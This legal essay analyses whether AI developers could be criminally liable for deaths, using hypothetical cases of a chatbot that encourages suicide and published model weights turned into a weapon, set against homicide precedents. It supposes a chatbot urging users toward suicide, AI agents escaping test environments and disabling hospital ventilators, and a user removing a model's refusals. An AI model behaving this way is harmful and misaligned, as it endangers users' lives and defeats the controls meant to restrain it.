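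Few people have explicitly compared AI developers to this gunman. Newport comes closest. AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, and he once compared giving them hacking tools to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He now writes that, as the agents grow more powerful, it is becoming more like "mounting Gatling guns on a pack of horses" and letting them loose in Times Square. He does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent by themselves, so his comparison does not depend on a risk of extinction. David Krueger's remark that AI companies have put a gun to everyone's head is a different comparison, because that gun has not yet been fired.

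A good deal of evidence supports the first premise. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", according to Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Days later, Dario Amodei warned in an essay that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, as Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that observers grade Anthropic on a curve, and that in a normal industry nobody would praise the restraint of a company whose chief executive admits to endangering billions of people.

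Krueger told Canada's parliament that it is "demonstrably false" that such warnings are a publicity stunt, because researchers had these worries decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He also said that the chief executives are desperate for something to defuse the race, according to openparliament.ca. If he is right, the executives know of a danger but are not indifferent to it, which makes recklessness easier to prove and extreme indifference harder. General fears about AI also do not prove that an executive thought a particular model was dangerous.

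Private gain matters less than the argument implies. The older California test required a "base, antisocial motive", but the state's Supreme Court has since told trial judges to use newer wording that does not mention motive. Knoller was convicted even though she made no money from walking her dog. Profit is relevant mainly because it is a poor justification for risking other people's lives, and a charity that released the same model with the same knowledge could be just as guilty.

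### How close is the comparison?

A shot into a packed crowd is quite likely to hit someone. The chance that an AI release will kill someone depends partly on whether the act is the whole launch or a single conversation. Suppose again that suicidal users have 100,000 conversations with the chatbot in Case A and it encourages suicide in 1,200 of them. If one in 200 of those leads to a death that would not otherwise have happened, the company can expect six deaths. Each conversation then has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of causing a death, but the launch has a 99.8% chance of causing at least one, far higher than the chance in *Malone*.

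The prosecutor would naturally treat the launch as a single act. The defence would point out that building a motorway is also almost certain to result in someone's death, but is not a crime.

The probability is a much bigger obstacle in Case B. If the managers thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone would use their model to kill 100,000 people, a California murder charge would almost certainly fail, because the test requires a high probability of death, however many people might die. Under the Code, a jury that found the risk substantial might regard risking 100,000 lives as extreme indifference, even at that low probability.

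The gunman also causes death much more directly. Nobody else has to do anything after he pulls the trigger, whereas in Case A the user takes his own life and in Case B a stranger builds and uses a weapon. Another person's actions do not always help the defendant, though. In *Lovely*, a man pointed a loaded shotgun at a house and called for somebody inside to come out. The gun went off while someone was struggling with him, and the court held that he should have expected someone to try to stop him. But the killer in Case B was not trying to prevent a death, and courts are much more reluctant to blame one person for what another freely and deliberately does. Franzen worries more about people using AI to hurt and kill others than about AI killing everyone. If he is right about the danger, many future cases will involve another person's deliberate act.

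Shooting into a crowd has no social value, and the Pennsylvania judges stressed that Malone's act was "uncalled-for". A chatbot, by contrast, helps millions of people who are not suicidal. But Knoller also had a good reason to take Bane out, since he needed to relieve himself. Her crime was taking him out unmuzzled when she could not control him. The question for a developer is similarly whether it could have provided most of the benefit more safely.

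The company in Case B cannot recall its weights once it has published them, and in this respect publishing them resembles firing a gun or opening the lion's cage. The company in Case A can change its chatbot or switch it off at any time. This makes the launch less reckless, but it also means that the company has to keep justifying its decision to continue. If it learns of a death and leaves the chatbot unchanged, a jury may find the next death much harder to forgive.

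The comparison with a gunman understates developers' culpability in one respect, because developers have more time to think. A gunman may fire on a drunken impulse, and Malone had perhaps a few seconds between trigger pulls. The companies in Cases A and B had weeks to read the test results, ask for advice and change their minds, so their executives could hardly claim that they had no time to consider the danger.

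Finally, the gunman takes no precautions, while both companies took some. The company in Case A put a crisis-line number at the bottom of the screen, and the company in Case B trained its model to refuse dangerous requests. Such steps are evidence of concern for human life, unless the defendant knows they will not work. Knoller had Bane on a leash, but she had already written that she could not hold him. The managers in Case B likewise knew a competent programmer could remove the refusals within a day. A jury might give them little credit for a safeguard they expected to fail against anyone determined to misuse the model.

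### Russian roulette

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell accused governments of dereliction of duty for letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He did not accuse anyone of murder. He thinks the companies' chief executives all want to disarm but cannot do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

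Unlike someone who fires into a crowd, a Russian roulette player knows there is a good chance that nothing will happen, and hopes for that. *Malone* shows that this hope is no defence. Long's agreement to play did not help Malone either, so an AI company could not expect a consent clause in its terms of service to excuse a murder, and people who never use the model have not even agreed to those terms.

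The comparison also assumes that the risk of each release is known. Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has at least a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade covers every developer's models. If companies made 50 major releases in that time and each carried an equal share of the risk, each release would carry about 0.2%, like a revolver with 475 chambers. Pointing such a gun at someone for fun would still be outrageous, because there is no reason to do it. Russell's comparison therefore assumes that the benefits of AI do not justify the risk, and a prosecutor would have to prove that.

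### The drunk driver

In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (2026), the economist Dean Baker considers a harm short of extinction, in which an AI system hacks into a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes. He argues that drunk drivers know they are hugely increasing the chance of an accident, and they go to prison for it. He wants executives who push ahead without the necessary safeguards to go to prison too, especially since they do it for money. A revised version published two days later, *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* (2026), names Amodei and Elon Musk as well as Altman.

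The comparison to drunk driving has a major advantage over the gun, because driving is useful and only becomes a crime when someone does it dangerously. It also shows that the law can punish quite small risks. By federal estimates, American adults drove after drinking too much about 127 million times in 2020, and crashes involving drunk drivers killed about 11,650 people, or roughly one death for every 11,000 drives.

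But legislators have made drunk driving easy to prove. In most American states a driver is guilty if his blood alcohol is 0.08% or more, and the prosecutor does not have to show that he drove badly or knew he was dangerous. There is no equivalent test for AI models. Baker's comparison depends on everyone knowing which safeguards are necessary, and experts still disagree about that.

Baker accuses the executives of criminal negligence, which is much less serious than murder. Drunk drivers, however, are sometimes charged with murder. In *People v. Watson* (1981), a man drove to a bar, drank heavily, then ran a red light as he drove away and narrowly missed another car. He sped up to 84 miles an hour and killed a mother and her six-year-old daughter. The Supreme Court of California allowed prosecutors to charge him with murder, partly because the near miss had shown him how dangerous his driving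 was. California courts now warn convicted drunk drivers that they can be charged with murder if they drive drunk again and kill someone. An AI company that has already traced a death to a defect in its product has similarly been warned that the product can kill.

### The dangerous dog

Knoller's dogs are the best comparison for an AI agent that does harm on its own. Nobody set Bane on Whipple, and Knoller could not have predicted exactly what he would do. She was guilty because she knew the dog endangered people's lives, had ignored advice to train and muzzle him, and took him out among her neighbours anyway. Just Security calls her case a cautionary tale for decision-makers who know of specific dangers and take no reasonable steps to prevent them.

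Just Security contrasts the dog case with the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers, and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. A developer can expect similar treatment if its model has no record of dangerous behaviour and someone else was responsible for supervising it. The comparison with the dog case assumes that the model, like Bane, has such a record.

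It also brings in strict liability, an idea from civil law that does not belong in a murder trial. In American tort law, people who carry on certain abnormally dangerous activities may have to pay for the harm they cause even if they took every care. The keeper of a wild animal is a standard example, and Lawfare discusses whether strict liability could also cover AI developers. To convict the keeper of murder, a prosecutor would have to prove what the keeper knew.

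Dogs are a poor comparison for Case B because a man deliberately turned the model into a weapon. Publishing those weights was more like giving a muzzled attack dog to anyone who asked, when the new owner could take the muzzle off.

### The bridge

An AI company faces the same temptation to cut corners on a useful product as a builder who saves money by using poor steel in a bridge. The gun comparison leaves out this temptation. But the bridge comparison assumes a building code, and AI has no equivalent.

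Even when there is a building code, prosecutors rarely charge careless builders with murder. In 1995 the Sampoong Department Store in Seoul collapsed and killed 502 people. Managers saw cracks spreading that day but kept the store open. The chairman went to prison for criminal negligence, with a final sentence of seven and a half years.

### When Case A or Case B would be murder

The head of product in Case A comes close to meeting the mental element of the California test. He knew that his chatbot sometimes encouraged suicidal people to kill themselves, and he could hardly deny knowing that this endangered lives. But the prosecutor would also have to prove that the launch carried a high probability of death and that the chatbot caused this death. Under the Code, the crisis-line number and the engineers' work on a fix would make extreme indifference hard to prove. Manslaughter would be a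 much more realistic charge.

Suppose instead that the company had traced four suicides to the chatbot in its first month. The engineers offer to block all conversations about suicide that afternoon. The head of product refuses because the affected users spend more time on the app than anyone else, and he removes the crisis-line number because it gives those users a reason to leave. The 26-year-old man dies a week later. The head of product now resembles a gunman who has seen people fall and keeps firing. If the prosecutor could prove causation, a murder charge would be plausible in California and under the Code.

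Case B would need more drastic changes. The managers might have trained the model to design weapons, so that it had hardly any other use, and published it without refusals because they thought notoriety would attract investors. They might also have read messages from several people who were waiting for the weights to carry out attacks, and believed them. The release would then be very likely to lead to deaths, and almost nothing would justify it. The managers' lawyers would still point out that somebody else had chosen to kill. On the original facts, the model is useful to researchers and small businesses and an attack was always unlikely, so the managers were far less reckless than a man who fires into a crowd.

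## Manslaughter by recklessness or gross negligence

Manslaughter is the homicide charge that the head of product in Case A has most reason to fear, because a prosecutor does not have to prove extreme indifference to human life. In England, the prosecutor does not even have to prove that the defendant noticed the danger.

### The American offences

The *Model Penal Code* grades unintended killings mainly by whether the defendant was aware of the risk. Recklessly causing a death is manslaughter under section 210.3, unless the recklessness is extreme enough for murder. Negligently causing a death is negligent homicide under section 210.4. H2O's *Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)* reproduces both sections. The Code's ordinary maximum sentences are ten years for manslaughter and five for negligent homicide.

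For both offences, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant caused the death. If jurors doubt that he knew of the risk, they can convict him of the lesser offence, as the Colorado jury did with the skier Nathan Hall. An executive who persuades a jury that he did not understand his test results may therefore still go to prison.

States have altered this scheme. California, for example, treats a death caused by criminal negligence as involuntary manslaughter.

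### The English offence

The nearest English offence is gross negligence manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It applies only to individuals, since companies now face the separate offence described in the CPS's *Corporate Manslaughter*. In the leading case, *R v Adomako* (1994), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of an anaesthetist who failed to notice that a tube had come away from his patient's ventilator. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died.

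The CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, which is guidance for lawyers at the Crown Prosecution Service, lists five things that the prosecution must prove:

1. The defendant owed the victim a duty of care.
2. He negligently breached that duty.
3. It was reasonably foreseeable that the breach would create a serious and obvious risk of death.
4. The breach caused the death.
5. The breach was so exceptionally bad that it deserves criminal punishment.

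Even a risk of serious injury does not satisfy the third requirement. Albion Chambers' *When morality and the law divides* describes a serious risk as much more than minimal or remote, and an obvious one as present, clear and unambiguous.

The fifth requirement is vague. Lord Mackay conceded in *Regina v Shulman, Regina v Prentice, Regina v Adomako; Regina v Holloway* that his test was partly circular, because jurors decide whether the conduct was a crime by asking whether it was bad enough to be one. He thought a tighter definition would offer only "spurious precision". Later judges have stressed that even very serious mistakes fall well short of manslaughter.

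Jurors can hold a defendant's awareness of the risk against him, but they can also give him credit for inexperience or an honest belief that he was acting safely. The CPS regards ignoring colleagues' warnings as possible evidence of gross negligence. It also tells prosecutors that they cannot add up several people's failings to make one gross breach, so if twenty employees were each slightly careless about a launch, possibly none of them is guilty.

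### The eye test

On 15 February 2012, Joanne Barker took her seven-year-old son Vincent to an optician's shop in Ipswich for a routine eye test. An assistant's photographs of the back of his eyes showed a swollen optic nerve, which would have led any competent optometrist to send him to hospital urgently. The optometrist, Honey Rose, recorded no concerns and asked to see him again in a year. Vincent died five months later from a build-up of fluid in his brain. Surgeons could have treated it at any time before his final collapse, according to the Court of Appeal's *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017).

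A jury convicted Rose of manslaughter, and the judge gave her a suspended two-year sentence, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. Rose had broken her legal duty to examine the inside of Vincent's eyes, but the judges held that a court must assess the risk on what was known at the time of the breach, not on what a proper examination would have revealed. They wrote that an obvious risk is "not one which might become apparent on further investigation". They worried that under the opposite rule, any professional who skipped a routine blood test could be guilty of manslaughter if the test would have revealed a fatal disease. The Law Gazette explains that the result might have been different if Vincent had come in with symptoms that would have alerted a competent optometrist.

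Suppose a developer releases a chatbot without testing how it responds to suicidal users, and a day of testing would have exposed a lethal defect. Under *Rose*, an English prosecutor cannot rely on what the tests would have shown. She must show that the risk of death was already obvious, for example because people using a trial version had complained. She could argue that everyone in the industry knows chatbots sometimes encourage suicide. The defence would reply that every optometrist knows an eye test sometimes reveals a fatal illness, and that Rose, an optometrist, was still not guilty.

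*Rose* may even help a manager who has test results but does not read them, since the photographs of Vincent's eyes were already on the shop's computer. But if the testers' email had the subject line "Chatbot is encouraging suicide", that line would be a warning whether or not he opened the attachment.

Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, reads *Rose* as requiring a risk that was obvious to the defendant, rather than one that ought to have been obvious. A later case suggests that *Rose* gives defendants narrower protection than this. Andrew Winterton managed a building site where contractors had dug a drainage trench two metres deep, with vertical, unsupported sides, in ground prone to collapse. In September 2014 it collapsed and killed a labourer, Shane Wilkinson. Winterton said he had never seen the trench in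 that state, and his lawyers argued that after *Rose* the prosecution had to prove that he had. In *Winterton v R* (2018), the Court of Appeal rejected this argument and upheld his conviction, for which the trial judge had sentenced him to four years. The trench was bound to collapse eventually, and Winterton, who visited the site daily, did not need a special inspection to see the danger.

Gillespie (2017), a barrister, had predicted that *Rose* would help doctors more than people who run workplaces, because an unguarded machine can so obviously kill someone. He also warned that jurors may assume that ignoring an obvious danger is always grossly negligent, although obviousness and gross negligence are separate legal questions. A chatbot's defect is hidden before testing, like Vincent's illness, but is more like the trench once the chatbot has encouraged suicide in twelve of 1,000 test conversations.

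American defendants can make a similar argument. When courts decide under the *Model Penal Code* whether a person was negligent in failing to see a risk, they consider "the circumstances known to him", which do not include the results of a test he never ran.

### Locked exits

Barnett Welansky ran the Cocoanut Grove, a nightclub in Boston. By his own estimate it could reasonably hold about 650 people, plus up to 125 in a new lounge. On the evening of 28 November 1942, between 900 and 1,150 people were inside. A 16-year-old bar boy lit a match to see a light bulb in an artificial palm tree, and the tree apparently caught fire. The fire spread through the building within minutes and killed almost 500 people. An emergency door at the top of the basement stairs should have opened when pushed, but the club regularly kept it locked. Firefighters broke it down with an axe and found bodies on the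 other side. In *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944, Justia), the judges remarked that customers could have used an unlocked door to leave without paying.

Welansky had been in hospital for twelve days. The jury still convicted him of manslaughter, and the judge sentenced him to 12 to 15 years in prison. The jury acquitted his brother and an employee, who had taken over some of his duties.

The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the convictions. Welansky owed his customers a duty of care, and he had set up the system of locked doors and knew it would continue in his absence. It did not matter who had started the fire, because fire is always a danger in a crowded building. The court applied a harsher test of recklessness than the Code's. It held that a man who knows facts that would alert a reasonable person to a danger counts as knowing the danger, even if he has not thought about it or believes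 he is being careful.

But Welansky did have to know the facts, or at least have reason to know them. The prosecution had also shown that the club's wiring was defective. The judges said a conviction could not rest on this, because there was no evidence that he had any reason to know about the defect or that it had contributed to the deaths.

Under this reasoning, an executive who approved a dangerous chatbot could not defend himself by showing that he was on holiday when a user died. If he knew that such replies were likely, the prosecutor would not have to explain what triggered the fatal one either. A defect that nobody had reason to suspect would not support a conviction.

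### The Pinto

In August 1978 a van travelling at 50 miles an hour hit the back of a Ford Pinto near Goshen, Indiana. The impact forced the fuel tank onto a bolt, the car burst into flames, and three teenage girls died. The van's driver had open alcohol containers in his vehicle, but the local prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, instead charged Ford with reckless homicide. According to WRTV's *1980*, he used a 1977 law that allowed prosecutors to charge corporations. It was the first criminal prosecution of a company over a defective product, according to The Michigan Daily's *Ford found innocent in Pinto* (1980).

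Ford once calculated the costs and benefits of making vehicles less likely to catch fire. According to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (Waters, 2017), a change costing $11 per vehicle would have cost $137 million in total and prevented 180 deaths and 180 serious burn injuries. Ford valued each life at $200,000 and put the total benefit at $49.5 million, so Learned Hand's formula did not require the change. At $10 million a life, preventing the deaths alone would have been worth $1.8 billion, and the formula would have required it. The calculation is weaker evidence against Ford than its fame suggests, because Ford prepared it for a federal regulator and it concerned fires after rollovers in American vehicles generally, not the Pinto's fuel tank in a rear-end crash.

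The judge limited the case to whether Ford had been too slow, in the 41 days before the crash, to carry out the recall it had announced in June 1978, rather than whether it should have sold the car. The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors* (1980) reported that he also refused to admit documents that Cosentino considered crucial. After days of deliberation, the jury acquitted Ford, which had faced a maximum fine of only $30,000. Jurors later told interviewers that they thought Ford had been negligent, but not to the degree that Indiana's homicide statute required.

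The verdict is therefore poor evidence of how a jury would judge a decision to launch a product with a known lethal defect. The prosecution still had a lasting influence on later corporate cases, according to *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited* (Becker, Jipson and Bruce, 2002), which draws on interviews with 22 participants and observers two decades afterwards.

### Leather spray and the duty to recall

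In late 1980 a German manufacturer began receiving reports that its leather sprays were making customers ill, in some cases with fluid on the lungs. It changed the recipe early in 1981 and briefly stopped production and sales in April, according to Kirsch's lecture notes on business crime, *Wirtschaftsstrafrecht* (2010). At a special meeting on 12 May, the chief chemist told the managers that tests had found no toxic ingredient. They decided to improve the warnings on the cans but not to recall the sprays, and more customers fell ill.

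Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) largely upheld the managers' convictions in its *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990). The offence was causing bodily injury, since the case did not concern deaths, but German law uses the same principles of causation and duty in homicide cases. The court held that anyone who markets a product that endangers health, contrary to what its users are entitled to expect, has a duty to avert the harm, which for these managers meant recalling cans already in the shops. A manager could not escape liability by arguing that his colleagues would have outvoted him. For injuries that followed the meeting, the court treated the managers' fault as intentional because by then they knew about the danger and had accepted it.

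The court also held that prosecutors did not have to identify the harmful substance if they could rule out other causes of the injuries. This rule would help prosecutors in an AI case, because engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular sentence. But doctors can rule out most other explanations when somebody's lungs fill with fluid soon after he sprays his boots, and this is harder to do for a suicide, which usually has several causes.

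### A power line and a self-driving car

In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a nearly century-old transmission tower, and a live cable belonging to the Californian utility PG&E came loose. The resulting wildfire destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Prosecutors accused the company of neglecting an ageing line it knew was dangerous. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. Its chief executive entered the pleas one by one while the court displayed photographs of the dead. The company paid a fine of about $3.5 million, roughly $41,000 per death. Prosecutors charged no individual, saying they lacked the evidence.

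PG&E pleaded guilty without a trial while it was trying to get out of bankruptcy and settle its liabilities from the fire. The plea shows that a company may admit to manslaughter over poor maintenance, but not that a jury would have convicted it.

Earlier in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe as she pushed her bicycle in front of it. In March 2019 a county attorney announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. Prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

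Just Security takes the decision as a sign that makers of autonomous technology are hard to prosecute unless they clearly foresaw or disregarded a danger. But a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges does not bind anybody else. Months later, federal accident investigators reported that Uber's software was not designed to recognise pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk, and that the company had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. A different prosecutor with those findings might have looked harder at who had approved the design.

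### Why some prosecutions succeed

Jurors could see without an engineer's help that a locked fire exit or a trench with vertical walls might kill people, although engineers did testify in Winterton's case. The Pinto's design, including its fuel tank, had met the federal standards of its day, so Ford could present the case as a dispute between experts.

Welansky controlled everything at his club and Winterton was responsible for safety on his site, which also helped prosecutors. Decisions at a large manufacturer are spread across more people. Waters cites sociologists who argue that nobody at Ford consciously decided to sell an unsafe car, and that the decision grew out of the habits of the company and the industry. Prosecutors in the leather-spray case avoided this problem because the managers had met on a known date, heard about the injuries and made a decision together.

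The defendant's response to the danger also matters. Ford was already recalling the Pinto when the girls died, while Welansky was doing nothing about his doors. A more obvious culprit can make prosecutors reluctant to charge a company, as in Tempe, but it is not a legal defence in itself. Welansky was convicted even though a bar boy's match had started the fire.

AI developers make complex products and share decisions among many people, as Ford did. They also hold launch meetings and circulate test reports, as the leather-spray managers did.

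### Case A

The head of product would have trouble denying that the company owed its users a duty of care. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the defendants owed a duty sufficient to support a negligence claim. The judge was deciding whether the lawsuit could proceed and did not rule on whether the allegations were true. An English judge facing a new kind of relationship would ask whether the harm was foreseeable, how close the parties were and whether a duty would be fair. Testers in Case A had posed as suicidal users, so the company foresaw that some users would be suicidal. The prosecutor would also have to show that the head of product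 owed the duty personally, which is easiest if he made the decision to launch.

Next, the jury would compare him with a competent head of product. He might call rivals to testify that a failure rate of twelve in 1,000 was normal. The CPS accepts that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, and applies this rule to electricians and builders too. Gillespie thinks people outside medicine have no equivalent protection. Even if the CPS is right, the rivals would have to explain why a responsible company would not block conversations about suicide until the fix was ready.

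The risk was also obvious, at least once he had the report, and the harm it described was death, not a lesser injury. Whether the risk was serious is more debatable, because most suicidal users would never receive a lethal reply. But the victim talked to the chatbot every night for weeks. If he was suicidal for six weeks and each night's conversation had an independent 1.2% chance of producing a reply that encouraged suicide, the chance of at least one such reply was 1 − 0.988⁴², or about 40%. Not every such reply leads to a death, but few jurors would call the risk of death remote.

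Causation is the weakest part of the case. Suppose that among suicidal users whom the chatbot does not encourage, two in every 1,000 conversations end in death, and that encouragement raises this to seven. Then five of every seven deaths that follow encouragement would not otherwise have happened, so there is a 71% chance that the chatbot caused any given one. That is enough for a civil court but not a criminal one. English prosecutors lost a stronger case in *R v Broughton* (2020), about a man who failed to get help for his girlfriend after she took a drug he had given her. An expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at 90%, and the Court of Appeal held that this left room for reasonable doubt.

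The prosecutor in Case A has logs of what the chatbot wrote and how the man replied, as well as statistics. If he had written that he was going to call his sister and the chatbot talked him out of it, a jury could be sure that the chatbot had contributed significantly to his death. It would not have to be the main cause. The defence would still argue that he made his own choice.

If the prosecutor gets that far, the jury must decide whether launching was exceptionally bad or merely a serious error of judgment. The crisis-line number and the engineers' work on a fix would help the defence. The test report would hurt it, especially if the testers had advised against launching.

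The company's conduct after the launch could damage its defence more than the launch did. In England, a person who helps to create a situation that he knows, or ought to know, has become life-threatening normally has a duty to take reasonable steps to save the people in danger. The Court of Appeal stated this rule in *R v Evans* (2009), where a woman had put her half-sister to bed after a heroin overdose instead of calling for help. Under *Winterton*, a breach can continue for as long as the danger does. The engineers in Case A expected a proper fix to take two months, and the man died after four. The prosecutor would ask why the fix was not in place by then, and why nobody had switched off conversations about suicide in the meantime. Ford had to find and repair 1.5 million cars, but the company could change its hosted chatbot for every user at once.

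In a state that follows the *Model Penal Code*, the prosecutor would charge reckless manslaughter, with negligent homicide as the fallback. She could treat the launch as an act, so she might not need to prove a separate duty to withdraw the chatbot. Causation would be just as hard to prove.

Suppose instead that the company had never tested the chatbot with suicidal users and had received no complaints. *Rose* would probably protect the head of product from a manslaughter conviction in England. If a user's mother then wrote to tell him that the chatbot had urged her daughter to kill herself, and he filed the letter without investigating, he would lose most of that protection for any later death.

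### How exposed developers are today

Just Security concludes that the risk of criminal liability for developing a generative AI model is "currently likely low", at least for developers who intend no harm. It reads the Pinto and Tempe cases as suggesting that a developer's general awareness that a model might be dangerous is unlikely to lead to a conviction. Prosecutors would probably need to show something like a developer receiving repeated, credible warnings that its model was contributing to specific, imminent and serious harm, and then deciding not to adopt feasible and widely recognised safeguards.

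It predicts that the legal risk will grow as models become more powerful and people understand their dangers better, because the law will then require more precautions. Developers could expose themselves to prosecution by ignoring mounting evidence of misuse, omitting standard safeguards or suppressing internal warnings. Some prosecutors may also bring aggressive charges to try to set a precedent.

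Just Security's assessment is reasonable for the United States, where no jury has convicted an AI developer of manslaughter over what its model did. But it probably exaggerates how bad a developer's conduct would have to be for a conviction, because it takes its standard from Marjorie Knoller's appeal, which was about murder. The same jury convicted her husband of involuntary manslaughter, although he was not there when the dog attacked.

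## When a user commits the crime: causation and complicity

In Case B, the managers published the weights, but a stranger built the weapon and used it. A prosecutor could argue either that the managers caused the sixty deaths or that they were accomplices to the stranger's murders. To prove that they caused the deaths, she would have to link the killings closely to the release, but recklessness might then be enough for a conviction. An accomplice can be guilty even if the killer would have succeeded without his help, but he must generally have meant to help.

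### When another person's choice breaks the chain

An act is a factual cause of a death if the victim would not have died without it. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a dealer's customer died after taking heroin and several other drugs. Medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed but could not say that the customer would have lived without it. The US Supreme Court therefore overturned the dealer's conviction for supplying a drug that resulted in death. An AI developer could similarly argue that a killer would have found the same information with a search engine.

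Every murder has countless factual causes, including the murderer's birth, so courts also require a legal cause, meaning a link close enough to justify blame. In *People v. Kibbe* (1974), two men robbed a drunk man and left him half-dressed on a dark, snowy road, where a passing driver ran him over. New York's highest court upheld the robbers' murder convictions because a collision was foreseeable. Unlike a user who commits murder, however, the driver had not chosen to kill anyone.

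English judges are stricter about causation when the later act is a deliberate choice. Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for a man in his hostel, who injected himself and died. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction. It held that a supplier does not cause the death of an informed adult who freely chooses to take the drug. Kennedy's knowledge that the man would inject himself made no difference.

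American courts more often ask whether the later act was reasonably foreseeable. Under section 2.03 of the *Model Penal Code*, a reckless defendant can be guilty if the harm was of the kind he risked and was not "too remote or accidental" to bear fairly on his liability. Under New Jersey's version, jurors also consider whether the result was too "dependent on another's volitional act", which gives them a reason to acquit a developer when a stranger decided to kill.

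### The chewing-gum factory

In November 1976 an explosion at a Warner-Lambert chewing-gum factory in New York City killed six workers. The company dusted its gum with magnesium stearate, a powder that can explode when enough of it hangs in the air. Its insurer had warned it of the danger months earlier. A grand jury indicted the company and several managers for manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide.

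In *People v. Warner-Lambert Co.* (1980), New York's highest court threw out an indictment over a dust explosion. Nobody could establish what had ignited the dust, though prosecutors suggested a spark from a machine, or liquid oxygen that had formed on equipment cooled with liquid nitrogen. The defendants had known about the explosive dust, but prosecutors had no evidence that they could have foreseen what ignited it. The Massachusetts judges who upheld Barnett Welansky's conviction were far less demanding, since they thought it irrelevant how the fire in his nightclub had started.

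The *Warner-Lambert* rule would be most useful to a developer whose AI agent killed people in a way nobody could explain. Suppose a company knew that its agents sometimes escaped from test environments, and one shut down a hospital's ventilators through a series of software failures that investigators could not reconstruct. A New York court might dismiss the charges even though the company knew that escapes were dangerous. The rule would be little help to the developer in Case A, because the chatbot's last conversation with the victim was the kind of failure the testers had already recorded.

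### A phone call in Massachusetts

Conrad Roy was 18 when he killed himself in July 2014. Michelle Carter, who was 17, had spent days urging him by text message to go through with it. When he became frightened and got out of his truck, which was filling with poisonous fumes, she told him over the phone to get back in. She did not call for help. In 2017 a judge sitting without a jury convicted her of involuntary manslaughter and ordered her to serve 15 months in jail. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), and the US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in 2020.

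Roy had researched and prepared his suicide himself, and the trial judge did not think that Carter's text messages had caused his death. But Roy interrupted the suicide when he left the truck, and the judge found that Carter's instruction then sent him back. The appeal judges agreed that she had overcome his will to live, and they rejected her free-speech defence because she had used her words to commit a crime.

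The call was not recorded, and the main evidence of what Carter said was a message she sent to a friend two months later. The prosecutor in Case A would have much better evidence, since the company's logs contain every word. But Carter knew that Roy was in danger at that moment and told him what to do, whereas the head of product in Case A never spoke to the man who died and had probably never heard of him. A Massachusetts prosecutor would have to argue that launching the chatbot had the same effect as Carter's call, which would extend the reasoning in her case well beyond its facts.

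An English prosecutor in Case A would first have to deal with *Kennedy*. She could argue that a suicidal man whom a chatbot has influenced for weeks is not choosing freely. The Court of Appeal was open to a similar argument in *R v Wallace* (2018), where Wallace had thrown acid over her former partner and left him paralysed. He later died by euthanasia in Belgium, and the court held that a jury could find that she had caused his death. The jury acquitted her of murder, but even a conviction would have given a prosecutor in Case A little support, because Wallace had attacked the man deliberately.

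### The school shooter's parents

On 30 November 2021, 15-year-old Ethan Crumbley shot dead four students at his high school in Oxford, Michigan. His father had bought him the pistol four days earlier. On the morning of the shooting, a teacher found a picture he had drawn of a gun and a bleeding body, with the words "Help me". The school called in his parents, James and Jennifer Crumbley, who did not mention the pistol or take him home.

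Lawyers for James and Jennifer Crumbley argued that their clients' son had broken the chain of causation by deciding to kill. In Michigan, a later act breaks the chain unless it was reasonably foreseeable, and another person's deliberate crime usually is not. The Michigan Court of Appeals nevertheless allowed a trial in 2023, because the parents knew about their son's troubled state of mind, his access to a gun and what he had drawn that morning. The judges stressed that the usual rule still applied in other cases. In 2024 separate juries convicted both parents of involuntary manslaughter, and the judge sentenced each to 10 to 15 years. In 2025 she refused Jennifer Crumbley a new trial, although prosecutors had failed to disclose agreements with two school employees who testified.

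The Crumbleys' convictions are the best American precedent for blaming a developer for a user's deliberate killing, but few developers know as much as the Crumbleys did. They had warning signs about their son hours before he killed, and as parents they had a legal duty to control him. A company that hosts a chatbot might know as much about a user if its staff read his conversations, but a company that publishes a model's weights doesn't know who has downloaded them.

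### Removing a model's safeguards

The killer in Case B removed the model's refusals before he used it. The managers could argue that he turned a safe product into a dangerous one, and that they should not answer for his version.

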